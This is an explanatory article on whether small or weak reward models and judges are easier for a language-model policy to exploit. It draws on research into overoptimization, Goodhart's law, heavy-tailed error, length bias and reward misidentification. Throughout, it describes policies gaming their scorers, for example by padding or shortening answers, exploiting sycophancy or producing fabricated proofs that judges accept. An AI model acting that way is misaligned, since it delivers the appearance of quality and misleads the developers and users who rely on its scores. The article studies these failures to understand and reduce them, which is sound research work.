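# Are smaller or weaker reward models easier for a policy to exploit?

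## How a policy exploits the model that scores it

Developers of AI systems often train one model, called the policy, on scores from another. The policy writes an answer, a summary or a piece of code, the second model rates it, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Developers do this when no program can check the result and people are too slow or expensive to rate every output. An objective model is any learned model whose score is the target for training a policy or selecting its outputs.

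A reward model only approximates the true objective, which is what the designers want. Where the two differ, a policy can raise its score without doing the task better. This is called exploitation, or reward hacking, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In a well-known case from April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that endorsed nearly anything users wrote. The company withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models that the update used a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this signal outweighed the primary ones. The update had done well on offline benchmarks.

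In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if it or the true objective is constant. A useful but imperfect reward model is therefore always exploitable in principle, though its size or quality can change how soon and how far a policy exploits it.

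### Reward models and judges

The reward model, the older kind of objective model, learns from comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that people can choose the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert gives the example of two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering, and the other mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator marks the first as better, and the pair becomes one item of training data.

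The reward model itself is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt x and an answer y into a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another at σ(difference in scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training then minimizes

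loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) ).

If the chosen answer scores two points above the rejected one, the reward model assigns an 88% probability to the annotator's choice, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points below, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. The probability and loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes neither.

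The comparisons record which answer was chosen but not why, so the reward model can end up basing its score on any feature that happens to separate chosen from rejected answers in the data. This can happen even when every label is correct, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists it among the method's basic limits.

A judge is a language model that grades outputs in text. It can work from a prompt alone, with no comparison data, though developers often train it further. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, showed judges a mathematics problem with a proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used judges that read two stories and name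 the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning.

Many judges see no reference answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that such a judge scores how plausible an answer looks. One of Wang's examples concerns three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy's solution works out each number correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave this solution 0.82 out of 1.

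### From score to behaviour

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the objective model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of outputs that reach the user without changing the policy's weights. Suppose the objective model badly overrates a certain kind of wrong answer, and one in 500 of the policy's answers is of that kind. A single sample will almost never be such an answer, but a set of 1,000 has about an 86% chance of including at least one, which the objective model will then score above better answers.

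Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm described in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and the algorithm compares their scores. The update makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. If all the answers receive the same score, that prompt contributes nothing to the update.

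Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observe that best-of-n sampling searches near the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a rare kind of answer common if the reward model overrates it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that this may happen faster than real learning because a judge's errors may apply to all questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one.

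Both methods move the policy away from its starting point, and the usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ] over outputs y drawn from π.

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. At one nat, a typical output of the optimized policy is about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start. Reinforcement learning often penalizes this divergence by maximizing the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, language models often drift into nonsensical text that scores well.

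For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula for the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, follows from the ranks of the outputs. Let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a single random draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), whose logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over winners, and log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. At n = 1,000, the divergence is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. At n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried, it is about 10 nats, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats.

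Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL distance. It is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to include the same output twice, which is normal for long texts. But a policy with two equally likely outputs never moves more than log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. Reinforcement learning moves much further in KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so distances in nats can be compared fairly only within one method.

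### Measuring exploitation

Detecting exploitation requires comparing the reward model's score with the true objective, but collecting enough human ratings to measure that objective is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the higher-scoring one in each, and they trained reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized using only one of the smaller models and scored the resulting outputs with both that model, which gave the proxy score, and the gold model, which gave the gold score.

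*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is larger than the proxies to imitate the gap between human preferences and what a network of finite capacity can represent. The design thus assumes that the proxy is too simple to capture the truth. It also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge, which has 32 billion parameters, agreed with 79% of the preferences they inferred from Reddit votes on stories, so a high gold score is an imperfect measure of human approval.

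The simplest measure of exploitation is the gap between proxy and gold scores. Because reward-model scores have no natural zero, Gao and colleagues first shifted each scale to give the starting policy an average score of zero. The gap is then the part of the apparent improvement in the proxy score that is missing from the gold score. It is usually calculated from average scores, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that averages hide disagreements among the highest-scoring outputs, where disagreements affect training most.

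A different measure uses the shape of the gold curve. Under overoptimization, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. The height of the peak is the best gold score reached by training against the objective model, and its position, in nats, shows how much optimization was possible before further training did harm. Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a policy does well on its training prompts and badly on new ones. Lambert stresses that an overoptimized policy earns high proxy scores on new prompts too, so testing on new prompts with the same objective model will not reveal the problem.

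Where answers are checkable, as in school mathematics, the correct answer can replace the gold model, and experimenters can count false positives. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as right. Wang fixed each judge's acceptance threshold before training, at the level where it accepted 80% of correct answers, and then followed the quantity

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

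where FPR₀ is the false-positive rate at the start. A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later has h = 0.5: training has used up half of the room for further error. The step at which h crosses a set level shows how quickly exploitation arrives, and the level at which it settles shows how deep it goes.

False positives can rise without any early gain in real quality, so exploitation doesn't have to follow the rise and fall in quality seen in overoptimization. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed 1 minus accuracy, so it can reach 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Because the gap depends on both the policy and the judge, it is a poor basis for ranking judges that scored different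 policies.

### What "smaller" and "weaker" can mean

Discussions of small or weak objective models often conflate four properties. The first is the number of parameters, which is the easiest to look up and roughly indicates capacity, meaning how rich a set of functions a model can represent. The second is accuracy, or how often the model judges outputs correctly, which depends on where the outputs come from. Raychev and colleagues found that judges with higher accuracy on a fixed test often trained worse policies. The third is the simplicity of the function the model computes. In a simple function, the score depends on a few features of the output in a regular way, while in a complicated one it depends on many features in combination. A large model can compute a simple function, particularly under regularization, a training penalty or constraint that discourages complicated functions. The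 fourth is being weaker than the policy, which is a relation between two models and can change when only the policy changes.

In a hypothetical case, a bank trains a policy to answer customers' letters and tries three reward models. When asked to compare two replies, the policy itself picks the better one 80% of the time.

| Objective model | Parameters | Accuracy | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
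| A | 1 billion | 85% | many features of the letter, in combination |
| B | 30 billion | 75% | almost only length and politeness |
| C | 30 billion | 75% | many features, some of them accidents of the training data |

Model A has the fewest parameters and the best accuracy. B is thirty times the size of A but computes a simpler function. B and C match in size and accuracy, yet a policy would exploit B with long, polite letters and C with odd phrasings that nobody at the bank foresaw. If the bank then moves to a policy that grades letters correctly 90% of the time, A becomes weaker than its policy even though A hasn't changed. Real pairings can be just as hard to classify. Wang used a judge with 0.6 billion parameters to score a policy with 1.5 billion, and the two solved nearly the same share of problems.

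### Two opposing arguments

Lambert reports that John Schulman, who helped introduce the gold-model design, divides the errors behind overoptimization into three types. Estimation error arises when a reward model overfits its training data, approximation error when it cannot fit people's preferences perfectly, and optimization error when the policy trains too hard against it. Arguments for small reward models mainly concern estimation error, while those against them mainly concern approximation error.

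The argument for a simple reward model is that it has fewer ways to fit accidents in its training data, so its scores contain less random error. Random error matters because selecting the highest-scoring outputs also selects those the model overrates by chance. The remaining mistakes should be foreseeable, since they follow from a few features. For example, if the model overvalues length, the policy's answers will grow longer, which designers can watch for and correct.

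The opposing argument is that a simple model is easy to game because it leaves out some of the many things that make an answer good, so a policy has to satisfy only the few features the model measures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an objective model as a lossy compression of the true objective, with limited capacity as one cause of the loss. Outputs of very different worth, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, then receive the same score, and optimization favours whichever is easier to produce.

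## Random error: why fewer parameters might help

A reward model retrained on a different sample of comparisons will give somewhat different scores. This variation is random error, or noise, and the case for small reward models depends on them having less of it. The error is fixed once training ends. The reward model then gives an output the same score every time, so an output it overrates stays overrated for as long as a policy trains against it.

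### The optimizer's curse

Picking the highest score favours options whose scores were raised by noise, even when the noise averages zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. That average rises to about 2.0 with 30 options and about 3.2 with 1,000.

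In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call the same effect regressional Goodhart. They model a measure as the goal plus normally distributed noise, and argue that the effect is unavoidable when the measure is inexact.

The size of the effect has a simple formula. Let X be the true value of an output and Z the noise, independent of X, so that the proxy score is X + Z. When X and Z are both normal, the expected true value at a proxy score s is

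E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The best prediction of X from the proxy score is then a straight line whose slope is the covariance of X with the score divided by the variance of the score. Because Z is independent of X, the covariance is Var(X) and the variance of the score is Var(X) + Var(Z), so the slope is Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). Gao and colleagues prove that this formula also holds approximately when X is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range, whatever the shape of its distribution.

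Suppose best-of-n picks from 1,000 samples, and the true values and the noise Z are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's proxy score averages 4.6. On average, half of that comes from the true value.

| Var(Z) | Pairs ranked correctly | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
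|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 75% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 65% | 7.2 | 1.4 |

A noisier reward model gives its winning sample a higher score, but the sample's true value is lower. Cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.25 raises the winner's true value by 0.6, and the noisier model would need nearly 30,000 samples to reach the same value. These effects depend on the reward model's accuracy, so parameter count matters here only if it changes Var(Z).

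*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a noisy score. At Var(Z) = 1 the discount is one half. Halving every score corrects the forecast of each output's quality but leaves the same output on top. The discount changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, because a high but unreliable score can then drop below a slightly lower, more reliable one.

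Acceptance rules can make random error more harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that keeps a proposed change to itself whenever it measures an improvement. Suppose a change has a true effect of −1 and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1. The system accepts it about 16% of the time, and the noise in accepted cases averages 1.53. On average, the system therefore records a gain of about 0.5 from an accepted change that actually causes a loss of 1.

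### Does a smaller model have less noise?

The classical reason to expect less noise from a simpler model is that it has fewer quantities to estimate from the same data. In linear regression, the effect can be calculated exactly. With k independent, normally distributed features and m rated outputs, noise in the ratings adds k/(m − k − 1) times its variance to the squared error on new outputs. With 200 ratings and a noise variance of 1, this comes to 0.11 for a model with 20 features and 3.1 for one with 150. The smaller model therefore predicts better unless the 130 features it leaves out matter a great deal. With 20,000 ratings, the larger model's figure falls to 0.008, so using fewer features can do little to reduce this error.

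The formula applies only while features are fewer than ratings. At 190 features the added error is 21, and it grows without limit as the model nears the interpolation threshold, the point where it can fit every rating exactly, noise included. Past the threshold, many sets of weights fit the ratings exactly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest weights. If the features all have the same variance, the added error is then m/(k − m − 1), which shrinks as the model grows. At 2,000 features it is 0.11, the same as at 20.

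Researchers call this second fall in error double descent, and *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as an extension of the classical U-shaped error curve. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) measured bias (the error that remains after averaging over training samples) and variance separately in image classifiers. As the networks became wider, bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) found in a mathematical model that variance can become infinite at the threshold even when every label is correct.

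Variance is highest in medium-sized networks, but some remains in large ones. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) found that as networks grew wider, the variance due to randomness in training vanished, while the variance due to the choice of training data rose and then levelled off. On this evidence, a very large network may be somewhat noisier than a very small one, but adding parameters to an already large network should do little harm.

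Pretraining weakens the link further. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has learned from a large amount of text, so the comparisons only have to adjust it, and its parameter count is a poor guide to how much it must learn from them. Training few parameters doesn't remove the noise either. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share a 2-billion-parameter language model and differ only in a final layer of about 2,000 trained parameters each. They still disagreed about how much better one answer was than another. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports on ten identically trained reward models that scored answers from 1 to 20. The median variance of a good answer's score was between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the test set. Part of this was a constant offset between models, which doesn't affect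 rankings. The variance of the score difference between two answers averaged 2.37 on chat prompts but only 0.09 on reasoning prompts, so the noise depended heavily on the kind of question.

More data should reduce random error, though perhaps by less than the regression formula implies. Across a set of language tasks, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a weak correlation (−0.25) between training set size and the variance in performance across fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed.

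The most direct evidence on scarce data comes from Gao and colleagues, who varied the number of comparisons and parameters. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Any advantage of small models should have appeared where data was scarce, but none did. However, the experiment leaves out one source of noise, because the gold model labelled every pair consistently. Human annotators contradict themselves and one another, and a flexible model could fit those contradictions.

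Low variance also doesn't guarantee that a decision will turn out as well as predicted. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model is accurate on average, stable and well calibrated. The model ranks the most extreme treatment available highest, where data is sparse, and predicts a large benefit from it, but the actual benefit is zero. Fitting the line to another sample would lead to the same bad choice, because the error comes from the shape of the model and not from chance.

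### Why noise alone does not make quality fall

In the formula for regressional Goodhart, which assumes normal, independent noise, the expected true value always rises with the proxy score. Noise makes the expected gains from harder optimization smaller than the proxy score suggests, but it never turns them into losses. Yet Gao and colleagues found in experiments that gold scores rose and then fell. They conclude that the noise must violate these assumptions or that there is another cause, and they mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

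One assumption that can fail is independence. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study problems with right and wrong answers, where the scores of each group follow a normal distribution. Suppose right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. A small n then favours right answers because of their higher average. As n grows, the top wrong score rises faster than the top right one and eventually passes it, at roughly

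n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) ),

where μ is a group's mean score and σ its standard deviation. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25 instead, it is about 3,000. A modest change in how noisily a reward model scores wrong answers can thus decide whether best-of-n is safe in practice.

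Ordinary accuracy tests may miss this. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated a proxy with normally distributed noise that was largest for the worst outputs. In one setting, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet the true value of the best-of-n pick peaked at n = 32 and had fallen by 0.6 at n = 512, on a scale from about −1.7 to 1.7. They also prove that with this kind of noise, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking an output at random.

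### Heavy-tailed error

Even independent noise can cancel the gains from optimization if extreme errors are common enough. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given error size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. For example, an output with a very high proxy score might be excellent with an error of 9 or mediocre with an error of 10. The score is evidence of quality only to the extent that the smaller error is more likely.

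| Error distribution | How much likelier an error of 9 is than one of 10 | Expected true value of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | about 13,000 times | rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace (scale 1) | 2.7 times | levels off above the starting average |
| Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) | 1.5 times | rises, then returns to the starting average |

The last column follows from a theorem by Gui and colleagues that applies when true values have a maximum. Only the third distribution is heavy-tailed. Its ratio for errors of 99 and 100 is only 1.04, so the score carries almost no information about quality. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with a slightly heavier tail, true value peaked at n = 12 when the proxy's correlation with it was 0.5, and at n = 32 when the correlation was 0.95. The higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller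 but did not prevent it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for selecting outputs above a rising score threshold, and they show that a KL penalty may not help. Suppose proxy scores follow the Student's t distribution in the table, and a policy learns to produce outputs scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred. Its average score rises by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces outputs scoring above a million one time in 100,000, the average rises by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its outputs are unchanged, so their true value has hardly changed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal also determines whether over-optimizing is useless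 or harmful.

Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for random text looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for text written by a chat model. The larger model's scores for random text were harder to classify. A search for inputs that the larger model overrated found nothing dangerous. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so Kwa and colleagues attribute the declines that Gao and colleagues saw to dependence between error and true value. No finite sample can rule out heavy tails, though, because a very rare heavy-tailed component would show up only at a very large n.

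Two models from different families can't show whether capacity affects the tails. Gui and colleagues compared 13 reward models of between 1.8 billion and 340 billion parameters, using 32 answers to each question. On mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction-following, the four answers that each model scored highest were correct more often than the average answer. On programming problems, this failed for six models. Five of them were among the eight models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the sixth was the largest of all. In two families, InternLM2 and Starling, the smaller models failed and the largest did not. This suggests that small models are worse, but 13 models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in training data as well as size. Training can outweigh size. *HARVE* (2026) tested whether reward models prefer good responses to ones altered to exploit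 them, and a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 3 billion on most kinds of alteration.

Designers can also limit the tails without changing the number of parameters. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case, because no rare output can then score a million. However, bounding doesn't help with best-of-n, because squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 preserves their order, so the same output wins.

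The programming failures don't look like random error. Four of the six models ranked wrong programs above correct ones more often than not, and random error in otherwise sound scores would not cause this. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax and a description of what the function does.

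## Missing considerations: why a simple model can be gamed

Some reward models prefer long wrong programs. This is probably a systematic error, meaning that training on another random sample of the same kind of comparisons would not remove it. A model makes such errors when it is too simple to represent part of the true objective. As outputs change in some direction, the model's score keeps rising while their true value levels off or falls, and a policy can raise that score by moving in that direction. "Simple" here describes the function the model computes, not its parameter count.

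### Fitting a straight line to a curve

Suppose x measures how much detail an answer contains, and the answer's true value is x − x²/4. Detail helps up to x = 2, where the value peaks at 1, and beyond that it clutters the answer. The training answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model can only represent straight lines. In that range, the line closest to x² in squared error is x − 1/6. The best line for the true value is therefore

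x − (x − 1/6)/4 ≈ 0.75x + 0.04.

Ordinary tests would reveal almost no error in this line. It explains 99.3% of the variance in true value across the training range, and it ranks every pair of training answers correctly because both functions rise throughout that range. Yet a policy that optimizes it will keep adding detail unless the designers notice the trend and cap x. At first this helps, as the true value rises from 0.75 at x = 1 to its peak at x = 2. But at x = 4 the line predicts 3.0 when the true value is 0, and at x = 6 it predicts 4.5 when the true value is −3. The true value rises and then falls, as in overoptimization, even though there is no random error. More data from the same range would not help, because this is already the best-fitting line.

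A quadratic and a ninth-degree polynomial can both represent the true function exactly, but the ninth-degree polynomial has seven more coefficients that can fit noise. The table assumes 1,000 evenly spaced ratings whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Model | Typical error between 0 and 1 | Score at x = 4 (truth 0) | Score at x = 6 (truth −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.02 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
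| Quadratic | 0.003 | 0, give or take 0.3 | −3, give or take 0.6 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 0.005 | off by about 25 million, up or down | off by about 1.5 billion, up or down |

The ninth-degree polynomial is about four times as accurate as the line inside the training range. The highest powers of x dominate outside that range, and noise determines the signs of their coefficients. If the curve plunges, the policy stays near the training range and does little harm, but if it shoots up, the policy follows it out of that range. The quadratic does well because its form matches that of the true function, but designers rarely know the right form in advance.

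*Embedded Agency* uses the term extremal Goodhart for cases where optimization goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal are correlated. It compares this problem to extrapolating from data, and describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour can change sharply as optimization grows stronger.

### When the proxy omits a feature

The line at least responds to x, but a proxy can also leave out some features altogether, a case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, people want more of each, and all the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. An optimizer pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value.

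They prove that people can then end up arbitrarily badly off. For any utility level u, optimization eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Among all feasible states with a utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. Slightly lowering an omitted attribute in that state frees resources for a rewarded one, which raises the score further. The highest scores therefore belong to states with utility below u, and an optimizer that keeps raising the score must end up there. The argument requires the feasible states above each utility level to form a bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

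An example with two attributes, a and b, shows how utility can fall without limit. Utility is a + b, both attributes start at zero, and the resource constraint is e^a + e^b ≤ 2. If the proxy is a alone, the optimizer raises a towards its upper limit of log 2, about 0.6931, and b falls to log(2 − e^a). At a = 0.690, b is −5.1, and at a = 0.693 it is −8.1. Raising the proxy by 0.003 therefore lowers b by three units, and b falls faster still as a gets closer to log 2.

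The loss of utility is finite if the attributes the proxy omits cannot fall below some minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality, which start at 3 each. The other two start at 6.4 each, and no attribute can go below zero. As the proxy is optimized, utility first rises from 18.8 to 20, where all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, where diversity and community well-being are both zero.

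The result depends on assumptions that do not always hold for language models. It assumes that attributes compete for a resource, as when flattery leaves less room for facts in an answer of fixed length. If a policy can improve the rewarded features without worsening the others, the loss may not occur. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the omitted attributes stay at their starting values, every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. The result also assumes that optimization continues indefinitely against a fixed proxy, but developers can stop training or update the reward model. Near the starting point, a proxy built from the attributes that matter most per unit of resource produces real gains, as long as the optimizer wastes none of that resource.

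The theorem also does not imply that a smaller proxy will do worse in the long run. It guarantees eventual failure whether a proxy omits one attribute or three. It does not depend on parameter count either, so it applies equally to large and small reward models that ignore an attribute.

Wang and Huang (2026) model a gradual loss in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, an AI system divides limited effort among several kinds of quality, but the evaluator scores only some of them. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the system's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designers' goals. They prove that unscored qualities never receive more effort than they should, and usually receive less. For example, suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluator scores only the first, with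 its correct weight. At λ = 0.5, the first quality gets 80% of the effort and total value is 5% below the best possible. At λ = 0.9, it gets 99% and the shortfall is 23%. A quality that is scored but given too little weight can also lose effort.

### Length and style

A reward model can also go wrong by relying on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, a problem called causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If informative answers tend to be both better and longer, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Optimization then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for traits, such as verbosity and heavy formatting, that remain influential when a model compresses a complex objective into one number. A policy can usually produce these traits more easily than it can improve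 its reasoning.

Length is only one such trait. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do little better than chance on the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured several such biases in five reward models. For each school mathematics problem, they paired a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, about 180 words, and then with a padded version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words. A model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often in both cases. They also measured how much accuracy fell when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, and how often a model favoured a user's wrong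 suggestion on questions it otherwise got right.

| Reward model | Accuracy, ordinary correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Points lost to hedging | Agreement with wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% | 31 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23 | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27 | 31% |
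| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% | 23 | 58% |

The DeBERTa model is a nearly pure example of a missing consideration, because it could not tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length. Its accuracy jumped only when the right answer was longer. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in the model's internal activations that separates padded answers from ordinary ones. The model's accuracy on padded answers fell to 46.6%, so all of its apparent skill on them had come from length.

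The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers selected training data to discourage a preference for long answers, and the models often score a short wrong answer higher than a long correct one. A policy could therefore exploit them by writing short answers instead of the padded ones that would have exploited DeBERTa.

The two Skywork-Qwen models share a training pipeline, so comparing them largely isolates the effect of parameter count. The larger model was more accurate, lost less accuracy to hedging and agreed with wrong users about half as often. But padding lowered its accuracy by 14 points, against 12 for the smaller model. The 8-billion-parameter AllenAI model agreed with wrong users more often than the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model, so differences in training could outweigh size. Fein and colleagues measured biases in the scores, not how far policies learn them,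 so the table doesn't show how quickly a policy would exploit each model.

### Reward misidentification

In an earlier paper, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did train policies. They first trained reward models on comparisons between movements of simulated robots, labelled using a known true reward. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

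| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification: the reward model has a low test error, but optimizing it produces a bad policy. The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so poor optimization did not cause the failure. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement had coincided with high reward slightly more than half the time in the training data, and the spinning robot moved far faster than anything in that data.

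The feeding robot's reward model failed in the same way as the straight line. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, so it peaked when the spoon reached the mouth. Nearly all the training movements approached from the front, so the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the patient's head. But this reward model was a neural network that could have represented the correct curve. It learned something close to a line because the training data rarely covered the point where the curve turned.

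Tien and colleagues also tested omission by hiding all information about the food from the reward model. Success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot that could not observe the food but trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, so the failures came from the information missing from the reward model. In the reaching task, joint angles and speeds don't affect the true reward, and success improved almost steadily as the researchers removed them from the reward model's inputs. Whether leaving out a feature makes a reward model easier or harder to exploit therefore depends on whether the feature affects the true reward or only correlates with it.

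Larger reward models gave no consistent benefit. Performance improved steadily with size only in the feeding task with the most data, about 52,000 comparisons. In the reaching task with the same amount of data, it rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest model. With 780 comparisons, larger models did worse. Tien and colleagues also measured how far a small and a large network were from the true reward, using a distance that is zero for equivalent rewards. The large network was closer on movements like those in the training data (0.21, against 0.23 for the small one) but further away on movements that the robots reached during optimization (0.71 against 0.60).

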